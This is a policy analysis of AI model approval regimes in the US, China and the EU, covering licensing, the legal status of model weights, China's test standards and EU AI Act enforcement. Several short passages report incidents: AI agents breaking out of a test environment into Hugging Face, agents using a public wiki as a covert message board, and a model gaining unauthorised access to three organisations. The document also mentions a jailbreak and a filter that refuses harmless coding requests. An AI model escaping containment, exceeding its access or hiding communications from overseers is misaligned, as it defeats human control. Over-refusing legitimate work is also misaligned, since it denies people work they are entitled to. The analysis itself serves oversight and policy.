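The Foundation for American Innovation supports FRONTIER because detailed technical standards written into law would soon be out of date, and because private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is less sure about relying on private assessors. It argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. SAFE AI would use government assessors, but it would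 need far more people than the roughly 30 who worked at CAISI in May.

The Institute was examining a different proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency would let every model through unexamined. Under MONITOR, the same agency would delay every model, including harmless ones. Congress would have to decide which mistake is worse, and adequate funding would reduce both.

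Some proposals focus on stopping a model that is already causing trouble. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than FRONTIER and says it arguably makes blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. A similar concern applies to any law that replaces the government's improvised powers with a fixed procedure, including FRONTIER in its July form. Such a law would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but officials would lose powers they can now use the same day. FRONTIER reduces this problem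 by letting the Secretary skip advance notice when the danger is too imminent to wait.

### Whether licensing weights restrains speech

A law that requires a licence before a developer publishes weights may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

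It isn't clear that weights are speech. Researchers publish them, study them and build on them, much as they do with source code, which some judges have treated as protected expression. But people don't read a file of a trillion numbers to learn what its author thinks, and most people who download one want to run it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs and similarly combined expression with function. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did.

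That reasoning could support a licensing law aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into computer networks, but not one that depended on a model's opinions, which courts would almost certainly strike down. Secret demands about a model's political answers, which the Center for American Progress fears, would therefore raise a constitutional problem as well as a political one.

If model weights count as speech, the timing of the restriction matters too. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would endanger national security. Officials who wanted to block the release of a model's weights would have a stronger argument if they could show that the weights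 themselves gave users a dangerous ability, which would probably require test results.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that licensed films, suggests what the free-speech protections Vagle recommends might look like. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time and then either grant the licence or go to court. The board had to prove its case there, and the court had to rule promptly. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks without clear standards. A secret framework for publishing weights would be vulnerable on the same ground.

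The July version of FRONTIER has several of these protections, including written reasons, time limits and a burden of proof on the government. It falls short of the film case in one respect, because the developer has to start the challenge. The Center for American Progress would require disclosure and access to the courts, and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction.

MONITOR would be harder to defend in court if it applied to published weights, because developers would need government approval before publishing. A deadline after which they could publish without approval would help it survive a challenge, but an agency that missed the deadline would have to allow publication even if the model were dangerous.

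## Rules for general-purpose models in China and the European Union

China has had something close to an approval process for models since 2023, while Congress is still debating whether anyone should approve a model before release. The European Union also has binding rules for general-purpose models, but developers can release a model there without prior approval.

### Which Chinese services need clearance

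China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), seven national authorities issued them jointly. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to internal research or use. So a Chinese hospital could probably use the dosing system from the earlier example without this clearance, since only its staff would see the answers.

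A draft of the measures would have required every public service to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a security assessment. Article 17 of the final text requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that this phrase still generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

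On paper, Article 17 adds little to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, under which a company filed some details within ten working days of launching its service. But officials have since built a stricter process for large models alongside that registry. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it in 2024, and describes these steps:

1. The company files its algorithm in the older registry, which is largely a formality.
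2. For a public-facing model, it also submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office, so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies to do this.
4. If officials are unhappy with the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again.

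The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run the tests themselves or only forward documents to the central CAC. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds no explicit legal basis for these repeated consultations and tests.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers have observed many companies merely registering their assessments. Matt Sheehan considers the process closer to licensing, because officials withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. As a result, a company stuck in the process may never receive a refusal that it could contest.

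By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products that call an already filed model. These products must display the model's name and filing number. The number of national filings was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so it grew by about two-thirds in ten months.

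Nobody outside the process can say how long a filing usually takes. Article 17 sets no deadline, and the CAC announces totals without waiting times. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may spend a long time repeatedly testing and retraining their models. The CAC also publishes only successful filings, so the totals don't show how many companies gave up.

### The questions and the pass marks

Most of the detail in China's rules is in a technical standard. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally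 only a recommended standard, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* describes it as the de facto benchmark for registering a large model. Some of the companies assessed against the standard helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek.

Both versions list 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods
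- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or a breach of privacy
- two failings in sensitive services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. At least 50 questions must cover each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 must cover each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

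The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. Without this set, a company could pass by building a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive.

Training data gets its own checks. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company tests a random sample and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category defined by Chinese internet rules. It repeats the test after collection, then filters everything that remains. The assessor finally draws samples to see whether the filtering worked, and tests the model's answers in the same way. These are the minimum samples and pass marks in the 2025 standard:

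| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
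| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 2024 version used the same percentages, but the sample was 4,000 items from the whole training set instead of 4,000 of each type. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before the service's own filters remove any, so users should see fewer bad answers than the figure implies.

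Under the 2024 version, the company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. If it does its own, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. The company can report that it does not meet a requirement, as long as it explains why. Officials therefore use the pass marks as a guide, and missing one doesn't automatically lead to rejection.

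### What the Chinese test can and can't find

The test is a fairly precise but narrow measure of how often a model produces forbidden content in reply to this kind of question. A model with a true rate of 88% acceptable answers would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 random questions. Sampling 4,000 training items measures the share of acceptable material to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the training set is. A standard set of questions is also quick to run on many models, which helps explain how the CAC could add 133 services in September and October 2026 alone.

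The overall score can hide a serious weakness. If one risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, it accounts for 2.5% of the score, so a model could fail every question on three such risks and still score about 92.5%. The score also treats all failures alike, so an insulting stereotype counts as much as instructions for a bomb. An average suits harms that are individually small, but it is a poor safeguard where a single answer could help someone kill many people.

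The test largely ignores dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, an examiner has to give it tools and a network to attack, which the standard doesn't require. The 2024 version advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China regulates a model's outputs more completely than any other regime it compares, but doesn't regulate AI agents. Agents carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs or sending messages, so a check on what a model writes can miss much of the harm they do.

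Updates after launch are another weak point. After an important update, the standard requires the company to repeat its own safety assessment and keep a record. In September and October 2026, only one service changed the details of its filing. Companies surely updated far more models than that, so most updates probably lead to no new filing. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in touch with companies after launch, as they do with other online platforms, so officials may catch some problems that the filing misses.

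### The AI Act and intended purpose

The EU built its AI Act, adopted in 2024, on product-safety law. Under that law, the maker of a lift or a toy states what the product is for, checks it against the legal requirements for that use and puts a CE mark on it before selling it. For some riskier products, an independent body has to check the maker's work.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their intended uses and predictable misuses, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The provider sets the intended use through its instructions, advertising and technical documents, much as a drug's label sets the use for which the FDA judges it.

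This works well for the hospital system because the supplier sells it to suggest doses, so an assessor knows which patients, drugs and mistakes to consider. The supplier takes on the duties of a provider even though another company trained the underlying model. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. Until then, the hospital would have to rely mainly on medical-device law. National enforcement is also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact point.

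Intended purpose is much less useful for assessing a general-purpose model than for assessing a product built on it. The developer could describe the model as an assistant for any lawful task, which would give an assessor almost no information, or could forbid medical use in its terms and leave the assessor with no medical risk to examine. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate duties for such models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the matter more urgent.

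### Duties for models without a stated purpose

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

The Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned US Diffusion Rule.

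The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, so notice may be due before training ends. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

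That flexibility helps keep the rule current as training becomes more efficient. The Commission could still impose the stricter duties on a very capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to designate a model, apart from the model's number of weights and business users. Developers of models near the threshold may therefore struggle to predict the decision.

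Once a model is in this category, its provider must:

- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its computers against theft and attack

These duties mostly stay with the original developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the hospital supplier would not count as a new provider, and neither would someone who removed a model's safety training with little computation.

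### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides some of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

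Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must still meet the Act's duties. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office expects providers either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and sets levels at which it will act. For each model it must then consider at least four dangers:

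- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- manipulation of people on a large scale

The developer tests the model for these dangers and judges how likely and severe the harm could be, taking the model's safeguards into account. It must also leave a margin for error in case the tests understate what the model can do. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold back the release. The Code normally calls for outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

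The developer submits the results to the AI Office in a model report by the time it places the model on the market. In some cases it can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and describe any outside evaluation.

None of this is approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. The developer sets its own risk levels, decides whether the model meets them and can start selling on the day it hands over the report. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for the result.

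### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties for models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to do so. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out what it can now do:

- demand documents and other information
- evaluate a model and require access to it
- order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk
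- restrict a model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Commission can fine a provider that gives a false or incomplete answer or refuses to give access. Before ordering any measure, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This procedure is slower than the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June, but it gives a company a better chance to answer the case against it.

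The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with it. More than 30 providers received them, according to Cornelißen, and Mätzler adds that those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

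In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it.

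On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

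Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties for models depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, while the Hugging Face break-in began inside a developer's own tests. If the Act doesn't apply at that stage, the Office may lack power over a model when its developer understands it least.

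The questions to the two companies were still the main enforcement news in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported at the time that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The Office has shown that it will ask for evidence, but not yet whether it would take a leading model off the market.

### A pass mark in China, a duty to assess in Europe

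Suppose a developer has a coding model that can break into well-defended company networks without help, and wants to launch it in both places.

In China, the model could pass review. Officials would question it before launch and could keep it offline, but they would mainly look for forbidden content, and the standard gives them no way to discover its hacking ability. In the EU, the developer would have to test for that ability and report the results, but it could then decide that its safeguards were good enough and release the model on the same day. Customers would already be using the model while the AI Office read the report, repeated the important tests and took any action. If the developer had published the weights, a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

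Critics of the Chinese system usually say that it serves censorship more than safety. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns for human rights in China, says that political requirements increasingly shape how AI systems are designed and operated. The standard supports this, since it requires companies to train and test models against content that harms the national image. It also covers discrimination, privacy and copyright, which concern other governments too, but those rules don't make the political ones less restrictive.

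*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) partly defends the Chinese system, arguing that its pre-release assessments and monitoring provide a foundation that officials could extend to more severe threats. Companies already submit evidence, open test accounts and wait for officials, practices that many legislatures would find hard to establish from scratch. The CAC would still need a stricter rule than a 90% average and examiners who can measure what a model does with tools, not just new questions about hacking in its question bank. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling with the number of filings and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models. That would free some staff for deeper tests, as long as officials defined high risk by capability as well as political sensitivity.

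Critics of the EU system argue that it leaves too much to developers and acts too late. Benifei's complaint about the blog post is one example. The AI Office also has few people to check what developers report. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A developer under commercial pressure could decide a borderline case in its own favor, and the Office might not notice for months.

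Defenders can reply that broad duties cover dangers that no list of questions would, and that a developer has to keep assessing its model after release. The possible fines are large enough to discourage careless assessments, at least if companies expect the Office to detect the carelessness. A full approval system would also require those 36 people to examine every new model with systemic risk, and they might delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones after a superficial look.

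That reply is a good argument against copying China's process, but not for having the report and the release fall on the same day. If developers had to submit the report a month earlier, the Office could concentrate on the few models with worrying results and raise objections before those models reached customers or attackers. Developers would lose some time, but the Office would not need to approve every model.

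## How each regime deals with uses the reviewer cannot foresee

A model could do well in both the Chinese and the European reviews and still suggest the wrong dose to a hospital's patients, because Chinese officials look mainly for forbidden content and European developers assess a few severe dangers. The older regimes leave similar gaps, because none requires a reviewer to judge every possible use of a product. Each limits the review to a question the reviewer can answer and leaves the other uses to someone else.

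For example, weapons reviewers leave decisions about each attack to commanders, and the FDA leaves decisions about off-label use to doctors. The table compares these arrangements with the Chinese, European and American reviews of AI models.

| Regime | Unit of review | Assumed uses | Evidence and threshold | Who decides | What reopens the decision | Who handles other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
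| Weapons law | A weapon, means or method new to the state | Normal or expected use | Technical and medical data, with no fixed pass mark | The state that wants the weapon | A changed function, a new treaty or new performance data | Commanders and their legal advisers |
| Drug law | A drug for a stated use | The use on the label | Controlled trials showing that benefits outweigh risks | The FDA | A new use or new safety evidence | Doctors, courts and insurers |
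| Aviation | An aircraft design | Flight within operating limits | Tests and analysis for each requirement, with numerical failure targets | The FAA, partly through company staff | A significant design change or a safety problem in service | Licensed pilots and airlines |
| Export control | An item with listed features | None for the individual item | Measurements compared with the list | Usually the exporter | A redesign, a new list entry or a government letter | Exporters, through checks on buyers and destinations |
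| China | A public AI service | Conversation with the public | A question bank, with 90% acceptable answers as a guide | The internet regulator | An important update, which the company reassesses itself | Companies that build on the model |
| European Union | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Uses that could cause a few severe harms | The developer's own tests and risk levels | The developer, though the AI Office can intervene | New risks, incidents or an AI Office evaluation | Makers of high-risk applications |
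| United States, 2026 | A "covered frontier model" | Hacking | Classified tests with an unpublished threshold | Officials, under a voluntary framework | No published rule | Developers and their customers |

Reviewers in the older regimes can ask narrow questions because they rely on fairly competent people to deal with the uses they leave out. A doctor or pilot can lose a licence, and a commander is subject to military discipline. Exporters aren't a profession, but they usually know who their customers are. AI reviewers rely mostly on developers and whoever buys from them.

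The American regime is the least settled. When the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet the executive order issued that month disclaims any approval requirement.

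### An agent on the developer's servers

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose agent that can browse the web, run programs and send messages. The developer advertises the agent for office work and programming, and keeps the weights on its own servers.

A reviewer using the weapons method would ask what customers normally do with the agent. An army can answer the equivalent question about a weapon from its own manuals. The developer can't write manuals for its customers, but it can study their requests. If many customers ask about medicines, medical advice is an expected use, even if the developer never advertises it.

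A reviewer using the drug method would consider only the advertised uses, and customers would be responsible for the others. A reviewer using the aviation method would set limits, such as requiring a person's approval for any payment. The developer could enforce many of these limits because every request passes through its servers.

The export method works badly for hosted models because customers never receive the weights. Just Security notes that export rules assume separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, but a hosted model keeps producing new answers for users who may be anonymous.

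Giving the agent access to bank accounts would justify a new review under the first three methods, since it changes what the agent does, but it would not affect an export classification based on the weights. In the EU, any later training by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. This rule is reasonable in the EU because the developer's duties continue after release, but in an approval regime it would let a developer get a modest model approved and then train it into a much more capable one.

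Permission is easy to withdraw at this stage. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours.

### The hospital's version

A supplier now fine-tunes the agent on clinical notes, using a service on the developer's servers. The supplier then connects the agent to patient records and sells it to hospitals as a tool for suggesting doses.

This would be a reason for another review under the weapons, drug and aviation methods, because the function and the intended use have changed and the supplier has modified another company's design. An exporter would probably give both versions the same classification, since dosing is not a listed feature.

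Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that under the FDA's existing approach, the device manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. The FDA's discussion paper, issued on 18 August, requests comments and doesn't change policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, quotes the agency as saying it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

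At least one company, UpDoc, has been through this process. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical-device software in which patients interact directly with a language model. Innolitics describes the cleared function as narrow and supervised by clinicians, with a fixed medical protocol behind the conversation. The FDA could review the software because UpDoc had greatly limited what the model could do.

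Under the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 25*), the supplier would become the provider of a high-risk system once the rules for such systems apply. The original provider would no longer be responsible for that system, but would have to give the supplier technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

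A doctor might use the tool for a newborn even though the supplier tested it only on adults. The doctor can reject the suggested dose and is responsible for the decision to accept it. Patients lose that protection if the supplier sells the tool directly to them, and Innolitics reports that the FDA may rate functions intended for patients as riskier because patients can't check the output.

A regulator could order the supplier to stop, and the developer could cut off access. But the developer could also withdraw or change the model for reasons unrelated to the hospital. If this tool had run on Fable, it would have stopped working on the evening of Friday 12 June. In its paper, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help device makers deal with updates to someone else's model. For a dosing tool, these should include a guaranteed notice period and a safe way to continue without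 the model.

### The published weights

Finally, the developer publishes the weights of the hospital version with the supplier's agreement. The developer then loses control of the model, even though the weights don't change and the stated purpose can stay the same. A reviewer who looks only for changes in the product would miss this. A review regime therefore needs to treat publication as a separate decision, even for a model it has already approved for hosted use.

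The weapons method would require each army that adopted the model to review it. Drug and aviation rules could still bind the supplier, but they would do little about a stranger who removed the dosing instructions and used the agent to write malware. American export controls ordinarily stop applying to software once it is published.

EU law leaves more duties in place. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of systemic-risk models keep their obligations even if the models are open source. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it, including an open-source general-purpose model. That requirement is awkward when anyone can download the model without contacting its developer. If a foreign developer explicitly excludes use in the EU, the company that brings the model into the EU becomes its provider,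 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A government can withdraw its approval of an open-weight model after release, but it can't retrieve the copies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them, including open ones. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. The article compares this objection to the argument that gun laws disarm only people who obey them.

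Peng's objection is strong for deliberate attackers but much weaker for accidents. Banning a faulty dosing model would protect many patients, because hospitals and cloud companies generally obey the law, but it would do little to stop a criminal who already had a copy.

### Waiting before publication

A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model later, but it can't take them back. This makes waiting valuable. Let B be the benefit lost by publishing a year later, p the chance that hosted use reveals a serious danger during that year, and H the harm that keeping control would prevent. Let r be the chance that someone else publishes an equally dangerous model anyway. Waiting is worthwhile if

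p × (1 − r) × H > B

Suppose B is $1 billion, p is 2% and H is $100 billion. If no equivalent model would appear, waiting avoids $2 billion in expected harm, twice what it costs. If r, the chance of an equivalent, is 60%, waiting avoids only $800 million, less than it costs, so the developer should publish. These figures are invented, but they show how people who agree about a model's dangers can still disagree about releasing it if they estimate r differently.

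Lawfare recounts that the day after the June order, a rival Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence that lets companies run it on their own hardware. The value of delaying a model depends on whether such published models have the same dangerous abilities. Delay is most valuable for a model clearly ahead of every published one, and has little value if the model adds little to what people can already download.

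The calculation also assumes that a year of hosted use would reveal the danger. Some dangers appear only after someone removes the safeguards, so the developer would need to test a version without them before publishing.

### When a change needs another review

The EU uses different tests to decide when changes to models and applications trigger new obligations. For models, the threshold is a third of the computation used in the original training. Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original computation reaches only about 3% of that threshold. Even above the threshold, the Commission requires whoever modified the model to document only their own changes and the new training data.

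For high-risk applications, the trigger for reassessment is closer to the aviation rule on changed products. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that an unforeseen change requires a new assessment if it affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A small technical change can therefore require one. But the provider has some control over this, because a broader first assessment makes more later changes "foreseen".

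The test needs an earlier assessment to compare the system with, and Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually don't have one. He describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. The personnel department starts using it to compare job applicants, and it isn't clear whether this turns it into a high-risk recruiting system. If regulators decide too readily that such uses do, many ordinary users will become providers with heavy legal duties.

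Schnurr's hospital example shows that a change can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. One program scores patients' surgical risk, and a second uses those scores to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse. An approved update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, but it also shifts the scores, which makes the warnings less reliable even though the second program hasn't changed. Reviewing each product separately would miss this, so the hospital needs to test the combination after either one changes.

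The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* makes the related criticism that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements. Reviewers could address this by recording the assumptions behind each approval. For a general-purpose model, the record could list the abilities tested, the tools available, the safeguards and the form of release. Giving the model access to bank accounts or publishing its weights would then reopen the review, but correcting a sentence in its instructions normally would not.

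### Substitutes for licensed users and fixed limits

Most AI users have no equivalent of a doctor's training or a pilot's licence. Carpenter and Ezell note that professional standards and liability law help govern the use of approved drugs, while similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage. This gap is smaller in a hospital, where some users belong to professions, than in a consumer app, and it is largest when an agent acts by itself. Schnurr warns that an agent connected to a company's systems could begin high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. Article 25 fits this case poorly because it depends on a deliberate change of purpose.

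Limits on a model are also less stable than those on an aircraft. A maximum take-off weight means the same thing on every flight, but users can try to write prompts that get a model to break its instructions. The FDA's paper suggests testing whether a medical device stays within its purpose during long conversations and under hostile prompts. Innolitics adds that refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure.

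Identity checks and staged access can partly replace professional licensing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were the same underlying model. The company gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, and offered Fable to the public. A partner that misuses its access can lose it, much as a doctor can lose a licence. But these checks work better for a few organisations than for millions of people, as the June order showed. Choosing the partners also allows favouritism.

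**Enforced usage policies** depend on the developer noticing forbidden requests. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk should be lower, because Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and a developer can suspend someone who keeps trying. The company accepts that the filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

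A ban on certain uses may only shift the blame if nobody enforces it. Under Article 25, a developer can avoid its duty to help by saying that its system is not for high-risk uses. A developer could therefore forbid medical use in its terms and still profit from hospitals that use its system. Legislators could make the exemption depend on reasonable efforts to enforce the ban.

**Separate approval of high-risk deployments** works well when a company openly sells a product for a dangerous purpose, as the hospital supplier does. It misses users who drift into such a use, like the personnel staff in Schnurr's example. It also needs information that only the model's developer has. The FDA's paper suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that filing would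 not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information, which is a good reason to require it, as the EU does.

Duties on people who modify models make them responsible for their changes. These duties suit an identifiable supplier with a product to sell. They do little to stop an anonymous person from removing a model's safeguards and posting the result, especially if the duties apply only after a very large amount of retraining.

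### Reviewing the model, the application or both

The case for reviewing applications is that most harm depends on the setting. A reviewer of the dosing tool can find out which patients it serves, what happens when it is wrong and whether a doctor checks its output. Health regulators already understand these questions. Application review also spares the many harmless uses of a model from rules designed for hospitals.

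Attackers don't ask for approval, so if a model can help an unskilled person break into a power company, reviewers of individual applications will never see that use. Only the developer can test the model before anyone outside the company has it, and one test can protect against misuse by every later customer. Model review is also the only kind of review that can happen before the developer publishes the weights.

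A reviewer can't infer from a model's general abilities whether a particular hospital will use it safely. If model reviewers tried to cover medicine, law, education and every other field, they would need far more time and still know less than specialists. They would also have to delay a good programming assistant because it sometimes gave poor medical advice.

Using both kinds of review makes sense if each is limited in scope. The model reviewer could check for a few abilities that could cause severe harm and decide whether open release is acceptable, while existing agencies review applications where mistakes can seriously hurt people. The EU has a similar structure. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that duties there can apply to both the model's provider and the system's provider.

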